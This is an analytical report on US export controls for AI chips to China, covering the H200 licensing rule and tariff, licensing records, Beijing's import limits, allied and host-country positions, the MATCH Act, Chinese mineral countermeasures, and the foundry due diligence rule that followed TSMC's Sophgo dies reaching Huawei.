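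Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the industrial revolution, and the machines spread to the United States and continental Europe anyway. They find little evidence that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long, and think investment in research is a better way to stay ahead. The comparison is imperfect because a skilled mechanic could memorize the design of a spinning machine and take it across the Atlantic, which nobody can do with one of ASML's lithography machines. Some supporters of denying China the chips, such as Amodei, also want a lead of only a few years, which the historical record does not rule out.

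### From the H20 to the H200

The letter that stopped H20 sales in April 2025 left Nvidia with chips it could not easily sell elsewhere, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20. In August, the White House said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from H20s and comparable AMD chips sold in China.

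The revenue share had a legal problem because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained "back doors", which the company denied, and were discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

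On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell China the much stronger H200 and MI325X in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a summary on JD Supra. The decision followed a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Trump said the policy would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

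The administration also wanted to keep control of the decision. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a social media post arguing that the AI Overwatch Act would handicap Trump in dealing with China, ArcaMax reports. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill anyway, 42 to 2, according to Roll Call (2026).

### The January 2026 rule

BIS put the decision into regulation on January 15, 2026. Its rule covers chips that were already on sale in the United States on that date and that stay below two limits:

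| | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | under 21,000 | under 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 |

The MI325X is less than half a percent below the TPP limit, so BIS presumably chose the figure to fit it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews exports of qualifying chips case by case and can still refuse them. It offers this review only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. If Nvidia shipped an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, or sold one to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia, BIS would presume denial.

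The exporter has to show that the sale will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. This condition addresses the complaint that Americans would have to wait behind Chinese buyers.

The rule also caps volume. Its introduction limits a company's total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the company has shipped for use in the United States. The regulation itself applies the 50 percent limit to total TPP, counted from the product's launch, which is equivalent for a single product because every unit has the same TPP. If Nvidia had sold two million H200s for American use, it could sell up to one million to China. American purchases of newer chips would not raise that number, but the MI325X has a separate cap, so the total amount China can buy grows with each eligible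 product.

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips perform as the application describes. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a representative sample that it picks itself. These tests would detect a shipment of chips more powerful than the license allows, but BIS can't learn anything about the buyer from them.

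To learn who will use the chips and how, BIS relies on what the exporter certifies and what the buyer discloses. The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, and describes the buyer's physical security and procedures for screening customers. It also lists any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries who will rent the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that nobody will transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to a user not named in the application, unless BIS agrees.

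### The 25 percent tariff

The government collects its fee as an import tariff, which avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the license policy covers only exports from the United States, so the chips have to pass through American customs on their way to China.

Trump imposed the tariff on January 14, 2026, under Section 232, a provision of a 1962 law that covers imports that threaten national security. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that it applies to a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States. The annex to his proclamation describes two narrow ranges of specifications. The first, which includes the H200, covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which includes the MI325X, covers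 chips with a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and a bandwidth between 5,800 and 6,200 gigabytes per second. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* notes that the White House fact sheet names both chips.

Imports for American data centers are exempt from the 25% tariff on certain semiconductors, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Companies can often reclaim the duty on imported goods they re-export, but EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) explains that the proclamation doesn't allow this. The tariff therefore works much like a tax on sales to China.

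### How many chips have reached China

Mast published BIS's licensing records on November 19, 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Even if all the approved chips were H200s, the total is more than 17 times the three-year quota the AI Diffusion Rule would have given a country such as Poland or India. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists approvals that include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

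Few of these chips moved at first. The records mark the approved licenses "Approved, not shipped", and Kessler testified in July that there had been "very few" shipments, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, as reported by James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By early November, several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong, Reuters sources said in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The number that has officially entered mainland China is therefore probably in the tens of thousands. (US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so for BIS the chips in storage there have already arrived.)

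Nvidia's reported sales seem too low to account for such a large stockpile. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales of Hopper products to China for the quarter ended October 25. At roughly $27,000 per chip, the price Reuters reported in late 2025, that is about 90,000 chips. Nvidia may not have recorded the rest as sales yet, or the anonymous sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

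On November 17, Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang as interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Beijing's own limits

American licenses stopped being the main obstacle to chip sales in 2026, because China also decides which chips enter the country. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, probably fewer than 200,000 in total. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models.

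Chinese companies would buy far more if they could. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $850,000) in mainland China, roughly three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that needs no license, with a total list price of over $35 billion. Those cards also run CUDA, so Nvidia can keep many Chinese developers on its software without selling any H200s.

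Beijing's policy supports the first two claims of the case for sales, since Beijing would have little reason to restrict American chips if they didn't threaten Chinese ones. But the policy also keeps the United States from getting much of the promised benefit, because making China dependent on American chips requires China's cooperation. China allows Nvidia's chips for training, where its own are weakest, and reserves the rest for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers. Sacks said that China was "rejecting" the H200 even before BIS published its rule, according to *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

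### Whether conditions hold after the sale

Critics mainly object that the United States can't control what a buyer does with a chip once it is in China. American officials can inspect a Chinese data center only if the Chinese government agrees. A Chinese company that promised not to let the military use its chips could hardly refuse a demand from its own government, and a 2017 law obliges it to assist the intelligence services. Mast said in a House Foreign Affairs Committee release that the United States needs to be confident that exported chips will not reach the Chinese military.

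All four buyers named above are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list doesn't bar exports, and the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The checks before approval may also have been hurried. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

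The condition on model weights shows how hard enforcement would be. Taken literally, it would stop a Chinese cloud company from publishing a model trained on its licensed H200s, since anyone could then download the weights. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models. To enforce the condition, BIS would have to know which models a company had trained on licensed chips and which on other chips in the same data center.

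Nvidia says its licenses came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Huang argued in 2025 that the Chinese military would avoid American chips anyway because Washington could cut off the supply. But Chinese procurement records that Reuters examined in 2024 show that military institutes had bought at least small numbers of Nvidia chips after the controls began. Supporters can also argue that a buyer hoping for more chips has a reason to keep its promises, but that incentive is weak while Beijing rations imports and Nvidia has stopped shipping.

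A better reply is that BIS can limit the performance and number of chips sold, and can check both before the chips leave the United States, without having to police their use. If both limits are low enough, even a buyer that breaks every promise gains only a known amount of older computing power. On that reasoning, the cap of half of all American H200 purchases is the provision that most needs defending, but BIS did not explain in the rule why it chose that figure.

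## What allied producers, host countries and China want

Both American camps depend on foreign governments. Denying China chips works only if Dutch and Japanese companies also withhold chipmaking machines, and a cap on sales does little if Chinese companies can get more chips through Malaysia. The countries that supply the chip industry mostly share the American worry about China's military, but they want to set their own rules and keep selling to China, a large market. The countries that host data centers want to buy American chips and serve Chinese customers. China wants the controls removed, and it supplies minerals that all the others need.

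### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan has the clearest military reason to keep chips from China, which claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Taiwanese companies need a permit to ship "strategic high-tech commodities" to any organization on a government list, and in June 2025 the government added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to that list. The listing changed little for TSMC, which US law had barred from making Huawei's chips since 2020 and which suspended advanced AI chip orders from China in 2024. It matters more for smaller suppliers of materials and factory equipment, because some of their goods contain no American technology and so aren't covered by US law.

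Taiwan resists the United States mainly over where chips are made. It wants TSMC's foreign plants to remain less advanced than its plants at home, partly because the world's dependence on Taiwanese factories gives other countries a reason to care about the island's defense. When U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposed in September 2025 that half of the chips Americans need come from American plants, Taiwan's vice premier replied that her government would not agree to this split.

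The controls are difficult for South Korea because its two memory companies had already built large factories in China. Samsung makes more than a third of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its main memory chips in Wuxi. Both plants run on American machines and spare parts, so they need permission from BIS.

That permission has become less secure. BIS gave the companies one-year waivers in October 2022. A year later it made them "validated end users", which let their plants receive approved goods indefinitely without individual licenses. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year, and it also withdrew the status of TSMC's plant in Nanjing. BIS said it would license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but nothing to expand them or upgrade their technology. All three companies then received licenses for 2026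 only.

Under an annual license, Washington can threaten to refuse renewal every December. The ban on upgrades may do more harm in the long run, because each new generation of memory costs less to make per bit, and a plant that can't upgrade eventually can't compete. TSMC has less at stake, since its Nanjing plant accounts for only about 3 percent of its capacity.

South Korea's own export rules mainly protect Korean industry. Companies need government approval to export "national core technologies", which include advanced memory designs and processes. South Korea therefore has good reason to want controls that hold back Chinese memory makers, as long as those controls spare Korean plants in China.

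### Dutch and Japanese machine controls

ASML makes two kinds of advanced lithography machine. The newer kind uses extreme ultraviolet light and prints the finest patterns. The older "immersion" kind shines deep ultraviolet light through a film of water. SMIC has used immersion machines to make AI processors for Huawei by exposing a layer several times, so the older machines also matter to the chip controls.

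The Dutch government let a license for ASML's first extreme ultraviolet sale to China expire in 2019, after American lobbying, and has not allowed such a sale since. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed with the United States to restrict exports of other chipmaking machines. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Dutch began requiring them for newer immersion lithography machines in September. Neither government's rules name China as the target.

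In return, when BIS extended US law to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted equipment exported from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries, but not from South Korea or Taiwan.

The Dutch government objects to further export restrictions, and above all to being told to adopt them. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the latest American proposal "extremely ill-advised" and unnecessary given existing agreements, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). His trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). The European Union's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, also wants allies to agree on export restrictions through consultation.

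Money matters too, though perhaps less than the Dutch protests suggest. The research firm Morningstar estimated that the proposal threatens 5 to 7 billion euros of ASML's sales in China, or 15 to 21 percent of the company's 2025 revenue of 32.7 billion euros. But it said ASML could sell most of the affected machines elsewhere because demand is so strong. Even if ASML lost all its business in China, as Sjoerdsma claims it might, it could probably absorb the loss for as long as the AI boom lasts.

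### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the proposal, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, in April 2026. Its supporters argue that American companies lose sales in China for no benefit if foreign competitors make those sales instead. Senator Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, sponsored the Senate version with Democrat Andy Kim. His office says that allied companies are "backfilling" the tools that American companies may not sell (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026).

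The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) points to the hundreds of immersion machines that China has imported from the Netherlands, which need constant servicing from ASML. The primer overstates its case in describing allied companies as free of the restrictions that bind American ones, since the Netherlands and Japan have had their own restrictions since 2023. The actual gap between US and allied controls is narrower and consists mostly of older immersion machines, repairs, and sales to Chinese companies that US law, but not allied law, cuts off almost entirely.

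U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), the text introduced in April, asks two things of every ally that makes the relevant machines. It must refuse to sell them anywhere in China, and it must refuse to sell or service any equipment at all for certain plants, including those of SMIC, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. The bill sets a timetable, counted from the day it becomes law:

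- **At once:** American officials open talks with the allies.
- **Day 60:** They list the machines and plants that the controls must cover.
- **Day 90:** They tell Congress which allies have not agreed.
- **Day 150:** They certify that every ally has matching controls. If they can't, they extend US law to the machines of each ally that doesn't.
- **Day 240:** This is the latest possible deadline, if officials use a single 90-day waiver for allies that are already changing their rules.

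The list covers machines that no Chinese company makes in large numbers at close to the market leader's quality, on the reasoning that China gains little from buying what it can already make. It includes all immersion machines, regardless of precision, and some of the equipment for etching and for the vertical connections in stacked memory.

The bill would extend US law to more foreign products by dropping the usual requirement that they contain a minimum share of American parts. Any American content would be enough. So would a chip designed or made with American tools, and every modern lithography machine contains many chips that presumably were. Officials could instead restrict essential American components. ASML is vulnerable to such restrictions because it makes the light source for its extreme ultraviolet machines in San Diego.

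The new bans exempt existing foreign-owned plants in China. This protects Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, though their plants still need annual licenses from BIS. The definition of a covered plant is otherwise very broad. It includes any plant of a company that has a joint venture, joint development agreement or similar arrangement with Huawei, Hua Hong or another named Chinese firm, and this part of the definition doesn't require the plant to be in China. STMicroelectronics, a French-Italian chipmaker, has Hua Hong make some of its chips. Read literally, the April text could therefore cut off STMicroelectronics' factories in France and Italy, though the drafters almost certainly didn't intend that.

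ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that the act would make machine controls almost impossible to change, whereas an administration can now change them at will. This overstates the effect of the House text, which expires after five years. But five years is longer than a presidential term, and under the bill a president who wanted to trade machine sales for Chinese concessions would have much less to offer.

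By June, Dutch ministers had gone to Washington twice in a short time to argue against the act, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In early December, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, said the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported. But the negotiated defense bill released on December 8 includes it, Techkoll reports, and Sjoerdsma left for Washington the next day, with a vote possible that week. If the president signs the defense bill in December and the April timetable still applies, the allies will have until May 2027 to agree, or until August with the waiver.

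### The countries that host data centers

Malaysia shows what a host country can gain. In the first nine months of 2026, it approved data center and cloud investments worth 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion), or 35 percent of all the investment it approved, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). Across all sectors, Americans were the largest foreign investors over that period, with about 60 billion ringgit, followed by Chinese and Singaporean investors with about 38 billion each.

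Malaysia wants to keep working with both the United States and China. Techkoll reported on December 9 that the country is building two separate national AI systems with American and Chinese technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule of November 2026 makes that harder, because its new license requirement covers Malaysia, three of its neighbors and Brazil but exempts American-headquartered buyers. In the rule's introduction, the bureau threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion. The exemption makes the rule less harmful to host governments but also steers business toward American cloud companies, since a Malaysian start-up has to wait for a license that Microsoft doesn't need.

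None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly defied the rule. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply. He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We cannot simply accuse." His ministry went further after the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related companies. On November 24, it had Malaysia's investment agency tell data centers not to host or serve any of the seven. Since July 2025, the government had already required companies to get a permit before sending American AI chips out of the country.

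Singapore presents itself as a place where companies can rely on the law, so an American "high risk" label damages more than its access to chips. Its government said it doesn't condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws, according to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*. The statement did not commit it to enforcing those laws. In February 2025 a Singaporean minister told parliament that the country had no legal duty to enforce another state's unilateral export controls, though it would act against fraud and enforce multilateral controls. Within days of the new rule, Singapore and the United States agreed to work on arrangements for "continued trusted access" to American technology, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

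Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her government would scrutinize data centers more closely because it did not want Thailand to become a transshipment hub. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects.

The cost to these countries is still hard to estimate. An anonymous former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built, a guess based on operators having reserved about half of their future electricity for Chinese clients. A property consultant in Johor, the state with the most data centers, said investors had become more selective but had not left. The rule is also interim and open for comment until mid-January 2027, so host governments and their data center operators have a reason to bargain before they build or cancel anything.

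The Gulf states came under the license requirement earlier, in October 2023, and have bargained for chips with money and promises about China. G42, the leading AI company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed to remove Huawei equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In May 2025 the Emirates promised to align their security rules with American ones and to invest in American data centers, as part of an agreement to build a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That November the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. Malaysia and Thailand have less money to offer, so they have to reassure the United States mainly by enforcing the controls.

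### China's objections and countermeasures

The Chinese government has two main complaints. It says the United States calls ordinary trade a security matter in order to hold back Chinese industry, and it objects to "long-arm jurisdiction", its term for American laws that bind companies in third countries. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson made both complaints the day after BIS published the November rule, and also said the rule went against understandings between the two governments.

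China filed the first complaint with the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The United States replied that the organization should not judge national security measures. Even if China won, the ruling would have little practical effect at present, because the United States could appeal to a body that has had too few members to hear cases since 2019.

Beijing has weakened its second complaint by copying the American method. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese license to export goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 percent of the goods' value. It planned to review license applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or the machines that make them. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, among other things, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Lithography machines use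 such magnets to position the wafer, so a Dutch machine could have needed a Chinese license to be shipped to Taiwan.

Minerals are China's best answer to chip controls, and it has tended to use them quickly:

| American or allied step | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Dutch machine controls published, June 30, 2023 | Licenses required for gallium and germanium, July 3 |
| BIS controls on HBM and more machines, December 2, 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States, December 3 |
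| New American tariffs, April 2, 2025 | Licenses required for seven rare earths, April 4 |
| Entity List extended to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, September 29, 2025 | The 0.1 percent rule, October 9 |

China produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics. Beijing must have prepared most of these measures in advance, because a licensing system takes more than a day to draft. The dates therefore show when Beijing chose to act, but they don't prove that a particular American step caused each measure.

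The rare earth licenses that China began requiring in 2025 worked, leaving car factories outside China short of magnets within weeks. After President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, both governments suspended the last pair of measures in the table for a year. China also suspended its ban on selling the three minerals to the United States. As part of trade talks, BIS had already lifted in July the restrictions it imposed in May on selling chip design software to China, and Lutnick publicly tied the return of H20 sales to a deal on rare earth magnets.

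Allies are more vulnerable to Chinese retaliation than the United States is. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips with a Chinese owner, because it feared that the owner was moving production and know-how to China. China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, which finished most of the company's chips, and carmakers in Europe and Japan began to run out of parts. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The chips cost a few cents each and had nothing to do with AI, but any government considering tighter export controls on chipmaking machines now has to take the risk of similar retaliation into account.

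On November 17, 2026, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the new BIS rule "should the US side insist on going its own way" (quoted in Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry did not specify any countermeasures and called for talks first. The threat came days before Trump and Xi were due to meet (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it was probably in part an opening position.

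### American reach or allied consent

Supporters of the MATCH Act think the controls work because US law reaches foreign companies. In their view, these companies comply, whatever their own governments want, because they can't do without American parts, software and customers. The Dutch and the European Commission think the controls depend on the consent of allied governments, which will eventually withdraw it if the US coerces them.

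The Huawei case is the best evidence that American export controls can change what foreign companies do. TSMC stopped making Huawei's chips in September 2020 because of an American rule, almost five years before Taiwan added Huawei to its own export control list. American sanctions on Iran had a similar effect outside the chip industry. When the United States restored them in 2018, the European Union forbade European companies to obey them, but large companies such as Total and Maersk left Iran anyway because the American market was worth far more to them.

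Extreme ultraviolet machines are the best evidence that chip controls depend on allied consent. Reuters reported in 2020 that American officials had checked whether US parts made up more than 25 percent of the machine's value, which would have let them block ASML's sale to China themselves. The share was below that threshold. The Dutch government stopped the sale under its own law, and this is probably the most effective chip control anyone has imposed, because no Chinese plant has received such a machine from ASML.

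Consent is slow, however:

| American control | Matching allied control | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei, May 2019 | Taiwan, June 2025 | 6 years |
| SMIC, December 2020 | Taiwan, June 2025 | 4½ years |
| Advanced chipmaking machines, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | 9 months |
| Advanced chipmaking machines, October 2022 | Netherlands, September 2023 | 11 months |
| Two older immersion models, October 2023 | Netherlands, September 2024 | 11 months |

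The shorter delays may have mattered more than the longer ones. Taiwan's delay made little difference for chips because US law already bound TSMC, although Bloomberg found in 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were helping to build Huawei-linked chip plants in China. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, while the Dutch rules were pending and then taking effect. Some of the increase came from stockpiling and some from ordinary demand for machines to make older chips. ASML could meet that demand because customers elsewhere had postponed their orders.

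The last row of the table shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. BIS first claimed authority over the two older immersion models, but its rule would not apply where an ally controlled them itself. The Dutch then took over the licensing, consenting to something US law already required. The MATCH Act works the same way, since American officials could lift the new controls for an ally that adopts its own. Even its sponsors seem to prefer allied consent and to see the reach of US law as the means of getting it.

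Enforcement also depends on who has to obey. ASML and TSMC are large, easy to find and unable to operate without American suppliers, so the US government can stop them with a letter. A trading company with a rented office has little to lose. Indonesian police raided a Megaspeed subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks with no processors in them, according to Ang. US agents need the host government's help to get customs records, search buildings or make arrests, and Malaysia's trade minister has made clear that he expects to see evidence first. So US law may be enough to control chipmaking machines and foundries, but controls on finished chips also need the consent of host governments.

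The MATCH Act would test this for chipmaking machines if it passes and the Dutch refuse to align. ASML's repair work in China would give early evidence, because it continues week by week and Chinese plants would soon notice if it stopped. If ASML's engineers stopped work at the listed plants on the deadline, even though the Dutch government wanted them to continue, American legal reach would have proved sufficient, at least at first. If the Dutch government ordered ASML to continue and it did, the act's supporters would have been wrong. A slower test is whether ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron start replacing American parts in their machines. That could take longer than the five years the House bill would last, and by then progress by Chinese toolmakers may have changed which machines are worth controlling.

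## Whether a foundry can tell what it is making

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Four years later, it learned that Huawei's AI processors contained dies it had made for another customer.

### The Sophgo dies

That customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened an Ascend 910B, then Huawei's most advanced AI processor, and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched a chip that TSMC was making for Sophgo, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times (2024). Reuters could not determine how the die had reached Huawei. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

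TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and told the US government. In November the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop sending Chinese customers certain designs for AI chips at 7 nanometers and below, Fortune (2024) reported. (Foundries name each generation of their process in nanometers, and a smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors in the same area.) The letter gave officials time to check whether other customers were passing chips to Huawei. TrendForce relayed reports that TSMC was reviewing Chinese orders one at a time and that phone and car chips might be spared.

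BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. It was one of 16 companies BIS added alongside its new rule for foundries, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) notes. Fourteen were in China and two in Singapore.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated that there were almost three million matching dies. A 910B has a TPP of roughly 5,000, so even two million dies could supply as much computing power as about 630,000 H100s, before any losses in packaging.

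The Commerce Department opened an investigation into TSMC's work for Sophgo, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that it could end in a penalty of $1 billion or more. The maximum penalty is twice the value of the transactions, so one of that size would require orders worth at least $500 million. Neither side had announced a settlement by the end of 2025. The outcome may depend largely on what TSMC knew, because the foreign direct product rule for Huawei applies to sellers with "knowledge" in the broad legal sense.

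TSMC said that it obeys the law and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. In its next annual report, it warned investors that a foundry's place in the supply chain limits what it can learn about the final product and its user. That is true, but TSMC could see that this order was unusual. The 910B's die reportedly measures about 665 square millimeters, more than four fifths the area of an H100's. A wafer holds about 80 dies of that size, so two million dies take at least 25,000 wafers. TSMC could have asked where a little-known designer expected to sell so many very large processors.

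### What a foundry can and can't see

A foundry can't make a chip without the layout file, so TSMC has a complete drawing of everything it produces. But the Bureau of Industry and Security points out, in the introduction to its January 2025 rule, that a contract can forbid the foundry to analyze the customer's confidential design files, and that even a foundry allowed to read them can find it hard to work out the chip's performance. The layout shows where billions of transistors go, but TPP depends on how many multiplications the chip completes per second, which varies with the clock speed and with which circuits the designer leaves switched on.

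Packaging can change the product after the foundry has made the die. A customer can order a modest die from TSMC and have another company combine it with more dies or with high-bandwidth memory. The foundry may then have helped to make a controlled chip, even if it described the die accurately.

In October 2023, BIS required foundries to treat a product as probably controlled if it would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, whatever the customer said about its performance. But BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the 3A090 limits, and a foundry that shipped bare dies might never see the memory. At the highest density usually quoted for TSMC's 7-nanometer process, about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, a die the size of the 910B's has room for about 60 billion. That exceeds the transistor threshold, but TSMC could have learned about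 the HBM only from the customer or the packaging company.

BIS therefore looked for facts that a customer can't easily misstate. The foundry knows which process it is using, and it can estimate a chip's transistor count by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. BIS calls this estimate the "approximated transistor count". It is usually higher than the true count, since few designs fill a die that densely, but the foundry can calculate it without opening the design file.

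### The presumption

The foundry due diligence rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It applies to logic chips made at 16 or 14 nanometers or below, or with non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a and that its designer meant it for data centers. The data center presumption matters for phone and car chips, because chips not meant for data centers are normally exempt up to a TPP of 4,800.

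The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **Designer:** An approved or authorized designer designed the chip and attests to its performance.
- **Foundry packaging:** The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is below a limit.
- **Approved packaging company:** A company on a BIS list packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

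If none of these applies, the foundry has to treat the chip as a data center AI processor, however slow it is. BIS aimed this presumption at the point where a chip leaves the foundry for its designer or a packaging company. It does not cover finished computers.

The transistor limits rise over time for chips without HBM:

| Year of export | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | under 30 billion | under 30 billion |
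| 2027 | under 30 billion | under 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | under 30 billion | under 40 billion |

The rule's introduction gives no separate figure for 2028. The count covers all the dies in the final package, so a designer can't pass by splitting a large processor into two dies packaged together. The designer could still put the dies in separate packages and connect them on a circuit board.

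BIS considers a chip below the limit "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, which seems too confident. Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometer GPU from 2020, has a TPP of 4,992 on a die of 826 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of 6.04. A die made in the same process with an approximated count of 28 billion transistors would measure about 307 square millimeters. At the A100's performance density, it would have a TPP of about 1,850. A data center chip with those figures falls under 3A090.a because its TPP is above 1,600 and its performance density is above 5.92. On the newer process that TSMC uses for the H100, a die just under the limit could have a TPP of well over 3,000.

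Such a chip would still be illegal to sell to China without a license, because the performance limits apply even after the attestation removes the presumption. WilmerHale describes the new checks as an addition to the foundry's existing duties. But after counting the transistors, a foundry would still depend largely on the customer's word for the chip's performance, as TSMC did with Sophgo.

### Approved and authorized designers

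The first way around the presumption is for the chip to come from a designer that BIS trusts. BIS named 33 approved designers in the rule. Twenty-six are American companies or, in the case of BAE Systems, the American arm of a foreign one. They include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet, Qualcomm, Broadcom and Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin-mining chips. The other seven are Infineon, NXP, Nokia, Sony, Mitsubishi, MediaTek and Realtek.

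An interagency committee decides who joins the list. It considers a company's record of complying with export controls, its ownership and business relationships, its history of buying advanced chips, and its ability to prevent diversion. The committee may inspect the company's premises before deciding. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau can't apply, because BIS thinks they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. A refused applicant faces no new license requirement, and BIS can still license its chips individually.

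Approved status removes the transistor limit, so a company that can't get approved has a reason to work with one that is. This is partly why ByteDance's arrangement with Qualcomm has drawn attention.

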